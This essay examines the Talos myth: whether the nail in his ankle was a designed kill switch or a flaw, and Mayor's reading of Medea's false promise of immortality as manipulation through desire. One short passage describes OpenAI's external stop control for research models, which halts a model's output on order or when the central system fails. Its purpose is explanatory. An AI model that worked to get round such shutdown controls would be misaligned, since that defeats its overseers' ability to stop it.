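Exploiting a weakness requires discovering it first, and Mayor's accounts differ on how Medea did so. In the video lesson, Medea notices "a glinting bolt" on Talos's ankle as he approaches and suspects that it matters. In the 2019 article, she already understands how his body works and reasons that he will die if his ichor drains out. Mayor's article on Talos, Pandora and the Trojan Horse says only that Medea "knew the robot's weak point".

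All of these are reasonable guesses, but no surviving ancient author describes how Medea discovered the weak point. Apollodorus goes straight from the promise to the removal of the nail, and Apollonius's Medea shows no sign of knowing about the ankle. The part of the story that most resembles hacking, in which a clever outsider studies a system and finds its weak point, is therefore modern.

Prospect's *How the Ancient Greeks (sort of) invented robots* (2018) also has Medea defeat Talos "by figuring out his internal construction". She then puts him into a magic sleep and cuts the membrane in his foot. In the ancient accounts, Medea puts the dragon of the fleece to sleep, not Talos, and the membrane tears when Talos scrapes it on a rock. Replacing the scrape with a deliberate cut turns Apollonius's story into one about a killer who knows exactly where to strike.

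The phrase "kill switch" is modern shorthand that seems not to belong to any particular scholar's argument, and Mayor does not use it in any of these pieces. She comes closest to the idea in the Engelsberg essay, when she asks, "How can humans control, disable, or destroy a powerful, unstoppable machine?" For Talos the obvious answer is the bolt, so a reader might call it a kill switch. But in Mayor's account an intruder uses the bolt, and her warning is about intruders.

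Mayor reports that the science fiction writer William Tenn, in a short history of robots published in *Popular Electronics* in 1958, compared Talos's single vein and bronze pin to a "main power cable" and "a fuse". The cable comparison is fair, but the fuse is less apt because a fuse is a deliberately weak part that breaks to save the rest of the circuit, and nothing in Talos survives the loss of his pin.

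### Five kinds of weak point

Engineers leave weak points in things for many reasons, as Tenn's fuse illustrates. People discussing Talos can easily confuse five ideas.

A **kill switch** is a control that a maker deliberately builds into a machine so that the maker or owner can stop it. The red emergency button on a factory machine is an example. A kill switch may destroy what it stops. Many rockets carry explosive charges so that safety officers can blow them up if they fly off course.

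A **hidden back door** is a way in that the maker leaves on purpose and keeps secret, often even from the owner. A locksmith who secretly keeps an extra key to a customer's safe has one. The maker may want it for spying or theft rather than for stopping anything.

An **exploitable flaw** is a weakness that an opponent can use but the maker did not intend anyone to use. For example, a burglar might be able to lift a window catch with a knife.

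A **single point of failure** is a part whose loss stops the whole system because nothing else can do its job. The term applies whether or not the maker knew about the danger, and whether the part wears out or an enemy breaks it.

The remaining idea is **an opening that a thing cannot work without**. A fuel tank needs a hole for filling, and a boat needs one for draining. In *Works and Days*, Hesiod advises a farmer who has hauled his ship ashore for the winter to pull out the drain plug so that rainwater does not rot the hull. Pulling the same plug at sea could sink the ship, but the shipwright made the hole for drainage.

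One part can fit several of these descriptions. The farmer needs the opening that the ship's plug closes, but a saboteur can exploit it. If Hephaestus made Talos, a seal of any of these kinds would be a designed vulnerability in the broad sense that it resulted from how he made Talos. Calling the seal a kill switch or a back door also requires knowing what Hephaestus wanted it for.

### The argument for a kill switch

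The case for a kill switch has four steps:

1. Someone made Talos.
2. The maker fitted the seal as part of making him.
3. Opening the seal stops him.
4. The maker fitted the seal so that someone could stop him.

The last step of the argument does not follow from the others, although it seems to, which is why the argument is appealing. That step is also the only one that distinguishes a kill switch from an ordinary plug.

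Talos is a manufactured being in only part of the tradition. The online encyclopedia Mythopedia calls his manufacture by Hephaestus "the standard account", but notes that others placed him in the bronze race. Apollonius, who gives the longest account of his death, is among them. A kill switch needs a designer, so his version does not support reading the ankle seal as one.

It is plausible that the maker fitted the nail, but there is no evidence that he fitted the membrane, which could simply be part of a living body. In Frazer's translation the nail "was rammed home" at the end of the vein, and in Cook's paraphrase it is "thrust through". Both wordings imply that somebody drove it in, but Apollodorus does not say who did so or when. The nail could also be a repair, added after Talos was finished because his ankle leaked. Nothing in the *Library* favours this explanation or rules it out. If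 Hephaestus did make this Talos, he is still the likeliest person to have driven in the nail.

Mayor usually calls the nail a bolt, which can make it sound easier to remove. "Bolt" can mean a plain pin, but many modern readers will picture a threaded one that can be unscrewed and screwed back in. Threaded fasteners did not exist in Sophocles' day. The Economist calls the nail a rivet, which makes it sound permanent. Nails can be removed, but people generally hammer them in to stay.

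The claim that opening the seal stops Talos has the best support. He dies in Apollodorus when Medea takes out the nail, and in Apollonius when he tears the membrane. He dies rather than merely switching off, and no ancient author has anyone refill the vein, replace the nail or revive him. The seal could still be a kill switch, as the example of the rocket shows, but Minos would lose his guard by using it.

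No known source shows Hephaestus or Minos using the seal to stop Talos, planning to, or telling anyone else how. Medea, an enemy, is the only person who deliberately opens it in a surviving text. The kneeling youth on the Montesarchio krater, if the vase does show Talos, is on her side.

Talos's death is not evidence that the nail was designed as a kill switch. The nail's obvious function was to keep the ichor in, and removing any plug that holds in a vital fluid will kill, whatever the maker intended. Talos would have died the same way if the nail were only a plug.

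Some better arguments support a deliberate control. Talos was dangerous, especially in the stories where he burns people to death, and a king who owned such a guard might well have wanted a way to stop him. The nail is also in a sensible place, because a drain works best at the lowest point and one at the ankle could empty a vein that starts at the neck. Someone standing on the ground could reach it, and since Talos attacked strangers, Minos could perhaps have walked up to him safely.

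These arguments show that a storyteller could have imagined a kill switch at the ankle, but they are weaker evidence that any storyteller did. A low drain would be just as useful to a smith who wanted to empty the body while he worked on it, and ancient bloodletting offers another reason to put the opening there. The ankle would also be a poor place for a kill switch on a guard who fought people coming ashore, because intruders could reach it as easily as Minos could.

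Another difficulty with treating the nail as a kill switch is that, on the most natural reading of the promise, Medea gets at it because Talos lets her. Minos would have needed the same cooperation, and if Talos obeyed him, he could have told Talos to stop. The nail would be hardest to reach when Talos disobeyed, which is when an owner would most need a kill switch.

OpenAI's stop control avoids this problem because it sits outside the AI model, whereas Talos carries his nail on his own body. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, explains how the company contains the models it develops. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞, a central system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stops if the central system fails.

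### Hera's throne

Greek storytellers did describe a device that Hephaestus made and knew how to release. Pausanias saw the story in a painting at a sanctuary of Dionysus in Athens. Hera threw Hephaestus out of heaven when he was born, and in revenge he sent her a golden chair with invisible fetters. When she sat down, she could not get up. Hephaestus would not listen to any of the gods except Dionysus, whom he trusted. Dionysus got him drunk and brought him back to heaven.

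In Mayor's reading of the Polion Painter's krater, Hephaestus is about to explain how to free Hera, while the satyr Silenus brings a tool to release the locks. Mayor compares this tool with the one at Talos's ankle and says such scenes show people using tools "to demolish or unlock" the god's inventions.

But unlocking a device is very different from destroying one. Silenus brings his tool to free Hera, with Hephaestus present and willing, whereas the youth on the Montesarchio krater uses his on Talos, who is already collapsing. No one has identified Hephaestus on that vase or on either of the other two kraters that show Talos's death. The resemblance supports Mayor's broader point that painters associated Hephaestus's works with tools, but it does not show that Hephaestus planned the nail as a release.

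The throne also shows what evidence for a maker's control would look like. The whole plot depends on the fact that only Hephaestus knows the release, so the other gods have to bring him back. Homer tells a similar story in Book 8 of the *Odyssey*. Hephaestus uses chains too fine to see to trap his wife, Aphrodite, in bed with the war god Ares. He undoes them only after Poseidon guarantees that Ares will pay compensation.

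Hephaestus uses the throne and the chains as traps to bargain with, so he must be able to open them. Talos is a guard, and a guard can do his job without anyone ever stopping him. The lack of a similar story about Talos therefore does not prove that no Greek imagined a control at his ankle. The stories of the throne and the chains do show that Greek storytellers could describe a maker's control when they wanted one, but nobody is known to have done so for Talos.

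The throne makes a hidden back door a slightly more tempting explanation than a kill switch. Hephaestus had already sent one gift with a secret mechanism, so he might have sent Minos another. Medea could have learned about it, since she grew up in a palace that contained Hephaestus's work, including her father's bronze-footed bulls.

No surviving ancient author uses this idea. Hephaestus has no known grudge against Minos, and nobody tells Medea a secret about Talos. Her experience with the bulls would not have taught her to look for a nail either, because she protected Jason from them with an ointment and did not open or disable any part of them. The nail was also not much of a secret if it was as visible as it is in Mayor's video lesson.

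### The exploitable flaw in four deaths

It is easier to show that the seal was an exploitable flaw than that it was a kill switch, which would require proof that Hephaestus wanted a way to stop Talos. For an exploitable flaw, it is enough that somebody made Talos, the maker did not mean an enemy to open the seal, and an enemy made use of it. We can safely assume the second condition for any guard. Even if Minos did have a kill switch, Medea would have been exploiting it when she pulled the nail, since he would not have meant an enemy to use it.

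The four ancient versions of Talos's death meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Death | What happens at the ankle | Does the killer target it? | Does "exploitable flaw" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil eye | Talos tears the membrane on a rock | Apollonius gives no sign of it | Poorly: the weakness matters, but Talos has no named maker and Medea attacks his eyes |
| Drugs | Apollodorus mentions nothing | No | No, unless the flaw is in his mind |
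| False promise | Medea takes out the nail | Yes | Well, if Hephaestus made him |
| Arrow | Poeas shoots him there | Perhaps | Fairly well, if Poeas aimed and Hephaestus made Talos |

Medea uses the evil eye to attack what Talos sees, and he tears the membrane himself. Calling this a hack would mean saying that she interfered with his senses and that the damage happened to reach his ankle. That description is defensible, but Mayor gives a different one, in which Medea removes the bolt.

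The version with the drugs fits worst. Being vulnerable to drugs that cause madness is a weakness, but Apollodorus does not connect it with the seal. This version also makes it less likely that the ankle was Talos's single point of failure, because if madness could kill him without anyone opening the vein, he had at least two ways to fail.

Poeas's arrow may be the simplest exploit. He needs only good aim and a reason to shoot at the ankle, without magic, conversation or access to the beach. Engelsberg Ideas, the video lesson and the 2019 article all leave him out. In Mayor's shorter pieces, Medea is the only person who defeats Talos. Her book may treat the variants more fully, since she said in a comment under Colavito's post about it that she discusses the many versions of the myth in detail.

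Mayor sometimes presents the different methods as stages of one attack. According to Smithsonian magazine, she describes Medea first trying to hypnotise Talos, then persuading him, and finally promising him immortality if he lets her remove the bolt. A persistent hacker might work this way, but in the surviving sources the gaze and the promise belong to different accounts. Either is enough to kill him, and Medea never resorts to one because the other has failed.

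The version with the false promise therefore best supports Mayor. In it, Medea knows about the nail, gets close enough to pull it out, and kills Talos by doing so. The only missing condition is a definite maker, since Apollodorus mentions Hephaestus only as a possibility.

"Flaw" may still be too harsh a word for the nail, since it implies that Hephaestus made a mistake. If Talos was a hollow bronze body filled with ichor, the nail could have closed the hole through which Hephaestus filled him. Talos could not have worked without that hole, which would make it a necessary opening like the one closed by the plug in Hesiod's ship. No ancient author describes anyone filling Talos, so this is also a guess, but it requires fewer assumptions than the kill switch because the nail only has to close a hole.

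If Cook's casting theory is right, the nail is a trace of how craftsmen produced statues, so it isn't a mistake either. Hephaestus could still have made Medea's work harder by covering the ankle with metal or adding a second seal further up the vein.

Greek audiences did not necessarily expect Hephaestus to make things that could never fail. In Book 18 of the *Iliad*, Thetis asks him for new armour for her son Achilles, who is soon to die. Hephaestus agrees, but although he is the best craftsman among the gods, he knows the armour will not save Achilles, and wishes he could hide him from death as surely as he can give him fine armour. Talos, a bronze guard with one place where he could bleed, would have been consistent with this view of Hephaestus's work.

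"Hacker" describes Medea less precisely than "exploitable flaw" describes the ankle seal. A hacker often takes control of a system and makes it do something new, but Medea never gets Talos to guard the Argonauts or throw his rocks at someone else. She kills him, which is closer to sabotage. Colavito's objection that no Greek source describes programming also applies, because without a program there are no instructions for her to change. The comparison works if "hacking" means only that a clever outsider defeats a strong system through a small weakness. Science News reports a similar warning from Mayor, that modern algorithmic entities have weak points "just as Talos did".

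"Single point of failure" is the most modest of the modern terms and probably the most accurate for the nail. Apollodorus gives Talos one vein and one nail, and in the version where Medea promises him immortality, he dies when he loses the nail. The term applies whatever the reason for the nail, but it is less interesting because it leaves out Hephaestus's intentions and Medea's cleverness.

### The plug in the 1963 film

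Many people who picture Talos with a removable part at his foot are probably remembering the 1963 film *Jason and the Argonauts*. In the film, Talos is a colossal bronze statue on a pedestal that holds a treasure chamber. When the Argonauts land on his island, Hercules steals a huge pin from the chamber, and the statue comes to life and wrecks the Argo. Jason asks Hera for help, and she tells him to look to Talos's heel, where he works loose a large round plug. Steaming fluid pours out, and Talos clutches at his throat, cracks and falls.

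Medea has no part in the film's version of the episode. Colavito points out that the film moves it to the beginning of the voyage, before the Argonauts have met her, and he criticises Mayor for writing in her book that "Medea's trick" brought down the film's Talos. Mayor replied that the chapter refers to the film only twice, once to acknowledge that many people know Talos from it and once to draw a comparison with the audience's sympathy for him as he dies. She did not address the mistake about Medea, but it has little effect on her reading of the ancient evidence.

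The film's plug looks more like a kill switch than anything in the ancient sources. It is large and round, it fits neatly into the heel, and a man can open it in an emergency. Hera also knows about it and tells Jason, so he does not have to work out the weakness himself. But Hera is neither Talos's maker nor his owner, and Jason is fighting Talos, so by the definitions above he is an opponent using a weakness.

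The idea of a removable seal goes back at least to Apollodorus, and Tenn compared the pin to an electrical part five years before the film came out. But the film gave the seal a memorable shape and moved it from the ankle to the heel, which makes Talos more like Achilles. It also had Jason open the seal, as he does in several of Mayor's retellings.

Books and articles about the ancient Talos have helped keep the film's version familiar. Smithsonian magazine illustrates its article with a model of Talos made for the film, and Colavito says that Mayor's chapter includes a picture of a bronze cast of the model. Apollodorus describes only a bronze nail at the end of a vein, but a reader who sees those pictures and then reads the word "bolt" can easily imagine a part that Hephaestus meant someone to open.

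## The false promise as manipulation through desire

Talos could be killed by removing the nail in his ankle. Mayor argues that he let Medea, an enemy, pull it out because he wanted to live for ever and she used that wish against him. This argument relies on only one of Apollodorus's three versions of the death, and it assumes much that Apollodorus does not say.

### From a promise to an unplanned desire

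In Engelsberg Ideas, Mayor writes that Talos agrees to lose the bolt because he is "unaware of his own nature, susceptible to persuasion, and fearing death". In her 2019 article, Medea first guesses that such a lifelike automaton might have human-like desires. Mayor told the physicist Sean Carroll on his podcast *Mindscape* that Talos's makers did not expect him to have this kind of desire, or the human ability to make a bad decision.

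| Step in the argument | Basis in the *Library* |
|---|---|
| Medea guesses that Talos has human-like wishes | None |
| Talos fears death | None |
| Talos does not know his own nature | Only that Medea deceived him |
| Medea promises to make him immortal | Stated, as hearsay |
| Talos agrees to let her remove the nail | Not stated, but the likeliest reading |
| Medea removes the nail and he dies | Stated, as hearsay |
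| Talos had desires that his maker did not plan | None |

Saying that Medea guessed what Talos wanted adds little to the story, since nobody offers a bribe without some idea of what the other person wants. Saying that he feared death adds more. In the fifth book of the *Odyssey*, the nymph Calypso offers to make Odysseus immortal and ageless if he stays with her, and he refuses because he wants to go home. Greek storytellers evidently did not think that everyone would accept such an offer. Talos may have accepted his for some reason other than fear, such as liking the idea of guarding Crete for ever.

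Talos's ignorance of his own nature could mean that he does not know he is mechanical, as in the video lesson on Amara. This kind of ignorance is familiar from science fiction. Mayor (2019), in *Dioses y robots*, the Spanish edition of *Gods and Robots*, compares his slow death with that of the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and mentions the artificial people of the *Blade Runner* films, whose makers give them false memories.

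Medea's trick requires only that Talos not know what will happen when the nail comes out. He could know that Hephaestus made him and still believe her, just as patients who know they have kidneys can be wrong about what an operation will do to them. The promise is therefore no evidence that Talos mistook himself for a man.

### Where the wish came from

Mayor explains Talos's wish for immortality in more than one way. In the Spanish edition, Medea subdues him with drugs, makes him hallucinate his own violent death, and then plays on his emotions with her promise. The German edition, *Götter und Maschinen* (Mayor, 2020), puts the vision and the promise in different versions of the story. This is closer to Apollodorus, who separates the drugs from the promise.

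No surviving ancient text describes the vision. Medea had just prayed to the spirits of death, so she might well have sent Talos a vision of his own death, but this is a guess. Combining it with the promise gives Talos a motive that no ancient author mentions.

The vision also makes Mayor's conclusion harder to defend. If Medea used a drug to make Talos fear death, he did not develop that fear himself. The reviewer in the Washington Examiner goes further, writing that Medea makes the automaton self-aware and that this awareness terrifies him. On that account, Medea created the desire herself, a few minutes before she used it against him.

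Smithsonian magazine reports another explanation from Mayor, that Talos spent a long time among humans and seems to have picked up some of their traits, whereas Hephaestus's golden maids and self-moving tripods stayed with the gods. This would make the wish his own, but no ancient author describes such a change, and in the surviving stories the bronze Talos mostly throws rocks at people and burns them to death.

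There is also no evidence that Talos's wish would have surprised Hephaestus, though Carroll joked that it looked like bad programming, since Talos only had to run around Crete and throw boulders. Hephaestus gave minds to his golden maids, and Homer, quoted in a Gresham College lecture, describes them as having learned their work from the gods. In Hesiod's *Works and Days*, Zeus chooses Pandora's character when he orders Hermes to make her thievish, and Hephaestus could have chosen Talos's mind too.

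Giving a guard a wish to survive would be sensible. The wish might even follow from the job without anyone adding it, because a guard who cares about keeping strangers off Crete has a reason to want to survive.

The Washington Examiner's reviewer, who also builds machine-learning systems, gives Mayor some support. The reviewer thinks makers are rarely surprised by what they make unless the design has a bug or they failed to work out in advance how it would behave. Machine-learning systems are different because they often surprise the people who build them. A Talos who unexpectedly wanted to live for ever could fit either pattern, but a reader would need to know what Hephaestus expected, and no surviving ancient author reports that.

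In her book, Mayor is more cautious than in her shorter pieces, and writes that the myths never fully settle whether Talos has a will or feelings. She also cites recent studies which found that people attribute emotions to robots that behave like humans and have a name and a personal story. Talos fits this description. The same habit may explain why modern retellings give him a much richer inner life than Apollodorus does.

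### Four ways to defeat Talos

The four ancient versions of Talos's death imply very different things about his mind, and each corresponds to a different way of defeating an agent (anything that acts for itself).

| Way | Version | What the attacker does | What Talos must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding | Gaze | Turns his own movements against him | Senses |
| Disabling | Drugs | Takes away his sanity | A mind that can go wrong |
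| Deceiving through desire | Promise | Gives him a false reason to cooperate | Beliefs and a wish |
| Damaging | Arrow | Breaks his body | A body |

Only the false promise requires Talos to want anything. Poeas's arrow would work even if Talos had no mind. The promise is also the only method Talos could have defeated by refusing, if he did agree to lose the nail. Mayor therefore cannot use the other three versions to support her argument about desire, even though the gaze comes from a much longer and older text.

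Deception does not always depend on desire. Medea uses a simpler deception earlier in the voyage, when Jason has to fight armed men who grow from dragon's teeth. She tells him to throw a stone among them, and they turn on one another. In History Today's *Tyrants and Robots in Ancient Greece*, Mayor describes these men as automata that can only advance and attack. They feel the blows on their armour and react as if an enemy had struck them. Medea fools them with a false signal, without offering them anything.

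Talos must have a more complicated mind than these soldiers to fall for the promise. He has to understand an offer, imagine a future in which he cannot die, and prefer it to the future he expects. His work as a guard doesn't require this, since he could recognise a strange ship and throw stones at it with no more thought than the soldiers show.

Mayor does not always include the promise. In her History Today account, Medea discovers how to destroy Talos by removing the bolt, and Mayor does not mention what he wanted or whether he agreed. The Talos in this version could be a machine without any inner life. Mayor's claims that someone made Talos and that he had desires are independent of each other.

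### Does being bewitched require a mind?

In its review of Mayor's book, The Economist suggests that Talos must have had a mind, whether or not he had desires. If Medea's "mind-control powers" work on him, the reviewer asks, surely he is more than a machine?

Calling Medea's attack "mind control" assumes that Talos had a mind. Apollonius says that she bewitched his eyes, but ancient writers thought that mindless things could be bewitched too. The Roman encyclopedist Pliny the Elder, writing in the first century AD, cites two Greek authors on certain African families whose praise could bewitch, killing flocks and babies and making trees wither. If bewitchment could harm a tree, it could presumably harm a mindless bronze man.

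Unlike Pliny's families, who used words, Medea uses her eyes and sends out phantoms. An attack through the eyes suggests that Apollonius's Talos can see, and the spell may work by making him see things wrongly. This partly supports The Economist, but a dog can also see things that are not there, so the spell does not show that Talos has a human-like mind.

The version with the drugs offers better support, because Talos must have had some sanity to lose. But Apollodorus does not limit madness to humans either. In the third book of the *Library*, the goddess Artemis turns the hunter Actaeon into a deer and throws madness into his fifty dogs, which eat him without recognising him. Apollodorus uses the same Greek verb for what Artemis does to the dogs and what Medea does to Talos.

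The reviewer in Bryn Mawr Classical Review points out that Medea's drugs also work on the dragon that guards the fleece. Her success shows that the dragon was alive and could fall asleep, but hardly anyone would conclude from it that the dragon had human hopes and fears. The Economist's inference about Talos is limited in the same way. Bewitchment and madness suggest that he could perceive and perhaps think, but only the promise suggests that he could want immortality.

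The Economist also mentions a reading of Talos as a tragic figure who, like HAL, blindly follows his programming. Apollonius's Talos fits this reading fairly well, since he goes on lifting stones until his strength runs out. Mayor's Talos is almost the opposite, because he dies when he departs from his programming. In the version where Medea makes him an offer, Talos stops doing his job if he accepts it.

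### Pelias's daughters

Medea uses much the same trick on humans in the next section of Apollodorus. Pelias, the king of Iolcus, had sent Jason to fetch the fleece and caused the deaths of Jason's parents and younger brother while he was away. Jason asks Medea to find a way to punish Pelias. She persuades Pelias's daughters to cut up their father and boil him, promising to make him young again with her drugs. To convince them, she cuts up a ram, boils it and turns it into a lamb. They believe her and kill their father.

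In both stories Medea promises an escape from old age or death through an operation on the body that proves fatal. Pelias's daughters want this escape for their father, and they kill him themselves after seeing a demonstration. Talos presumably wants it for himself. As far as Apollodorus tells us, he has only Medea's word, and she takes out the nail herself.

Even so, Talos had good reason to believe her. According to Frazer's notes, several early writers said that Medea really could restore youth. She rejuvenated Jason's father, Aeson, in a lost epic about the heroes' return from Troy. Pherecydes and Simonides said she did it for Jason himself, and Aeschylus wrote a play in which she renewed the nurses of the god Dionysus and their husbands. Simonides also told of Talos in Sardinia, so he knew of both characters, though there is no sign that he brought them together. A sorceress who could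 restore youth might plausibly offer immortality too, although the two are different.

Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, a Latin poem of about AD 8, comes even closer to the story of the nail. Ovid's Medea makes Aeson young by draining his old blood and replacing it with a magic brew. She then tells Pelias's daughters to let out their father's old blood so that she can fill his veins with young blood, which she never does. Medea could have told Talos something similar, that his old ichor had to come out before something better went in, which would explain why he let her open the vein. No surviving ancient author gives her such a speech, and the promise to Talos may be older or younger than Ovid's poem.

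Medea's trick on Pelias's daughters is older than any surviving evidence of the promise to Talos. Frazer describes an Athenian black-figure vase, a type that went out of fashion in the early fifth century BC, on which the ram emerges from the cauldron while Pelias and his daughters watch. A later storyteller who wanted to get Medea close to Talos's ankle could have borrowed this trick, one of her best known, without having any theory about what artificial beings want.

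Mayor can fairly reply that the parallel supports her, because Medea treats Talos as she treats people and the trick works. The story does give Talos a human response, and a reader who thinks Hephaestus made him may find it striking. But Medea also fooled Pelias's daughters, who were human, so the trick does not depend on any special weakness in made beings.

Mayor's book discusses engraved gems on which Prometheus hammers together a human skeleton. The Bryn Mawr reviewer asks whether people in antiquity would have drawn a sharp line between humans and Talos if they thought a god had built humans too. When Carroll asked whether humans would then count as robots, Mayor called it a deep philosophical question and recalled that Plato had imagined people as puppets of the gods. For anyone who thought this way, a wish for immortality would be another thing Talos had in common with humans.

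### What could Talos have believed about himself?

Mayor told Carroll that ichor is what makes the gods immortal, and that Medea knew this. Mayor's account implies that Medea offers Talos something he already has and kills him by taking it away. It leaves open why a being filled with ichor would think he needed to become immortal.

Ichor did not guarantee immortality, which Homer attributed to the gods' diet. Talos died the first time he bled, although Prometheus bled repeatedly and could not die. In Book 3 of the *Argonautica*, Apollonius describes a plant that grew where Prometheus's "bloody ichor" dripped to the ground as an eagle tore at him. Medea makes Jason's protective ointment from this plant.

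Talos may also not have known what was inside him. His vein was sealed, so if he had never been wounded, he had never seen what ran in it. This would fit Mayor's description of him as unaware of his own nature. It would explain why he did not think he was a god, but not why he worried about dying.

A Talos from the bronze race would have a clearer reason to fear death. As the last survivor, he would know that his kind could die, because all the others had. Apollodorus leaves open whether Talos came from that race, so the fear of death that Mayor finds surprising in a machine may be ordinary in a Talos who was never a machine.

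Or Talos may have known about the nail and understood that his life depended on it. He would then have felt safe only while the nail stayed in, and an offer of true immortality would have been very attractive. Medea could have presented the nail as the one thing that still made him mortal. This explanation best accounts for the details in Apollodorus because it connects the promise with the removal of the nail. It also gives Talos a better understanding of his body than Mayor allows him, since he would have known where he was weak and been mistaken only about the cure.

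### Rubin's objection

Charles Rubin reviewed Mayor's book in *The Ancients’ Tech Anxiety* (The New Atlantis, 2019). He accepts that the story of Talos raises deep questions about control, desire and freedom, and that Mayor hardly has to stretch it to find them, but he complains that she does little more than point to them. He asks, "What does the story teach us about the control of automata?"

Rubin suggests that Talos's defence of Crete could be "a thumotic love of his own", meaning a spirited attachment to what belongs to him. The term comes from the Greek *thumos*, the part of the soul that feels anger and pride. Rubin would like Mayor to pursue questions such as whether the myth presents that kind of loyalty as good or as doubtful. He also thinks she passes too quickly over the link between automata and tyrants. In his view, the stories are more informative about why people want automata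 than about how the machines work.

Mayor does draw lessons elsewhere. She writes in Engelsberg Ideas that robots and AI do not always behave as their builders and users expect, and may make disastrous decisions on their own. She told Carroll that Hephaestus's devices are harmless in heaven but dangerous on earth, and suggested that people think carefully before letting such technologies interact with humans. In History Today she discusses tyrants at length and concludes that the problem is the motives of the people who control robots, not the science itself.

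These statements only partly answer Rubin. The warning about tyrants concerns Minos, who owned Talos, and Zeus, who had him made. It would apply even if Talos had no desires, and Mayor leaves the promise out of that article. The warning about unexpected decisions comes from the promise, but it depends on the weakest step in her argument, that Hephaestus had not planned for Talos to want anything.

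A better reply would compare Talos with the soldiers who grow from the dragon's teeth. Mayor told Carroll that those soldiers would be very hard to control if circumstances changed, and Carroll answered that they needed some judgement. In the version with the promise, Talos has enough judgement to listen to a stranger and consider an offer, which lets Medea destroy him. The soldiers cannot listen to anyone, and she destroys them with a stone. The two episodes suggest that giving a guard judgement makes it harder to trigger but opens it to persuasion. This answers Rubin's question about control, whether or not Hephaestus planned the desire.

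Rubin could fairly object that neither Mayor nor any ancient author makes this comparison. Mayor could answer that she never promised a doctrine. She says in her introduction that the stories are "good to think" with, and warns against projecting modern ideas of technology onto antiquity. In Smithsonian magazine, Gregory Nagy says much the same about myth.

Rubin's question about loyalty is harder to answer from the promise. If Talos loved Crete, he may have wanted immortality to keep defending it, and Medea would then have used his loyalty to kill him. If he wanted immortality only for himself, he abandoned his post for a bribe. Apollodorus's few words about the promise fit both readings.
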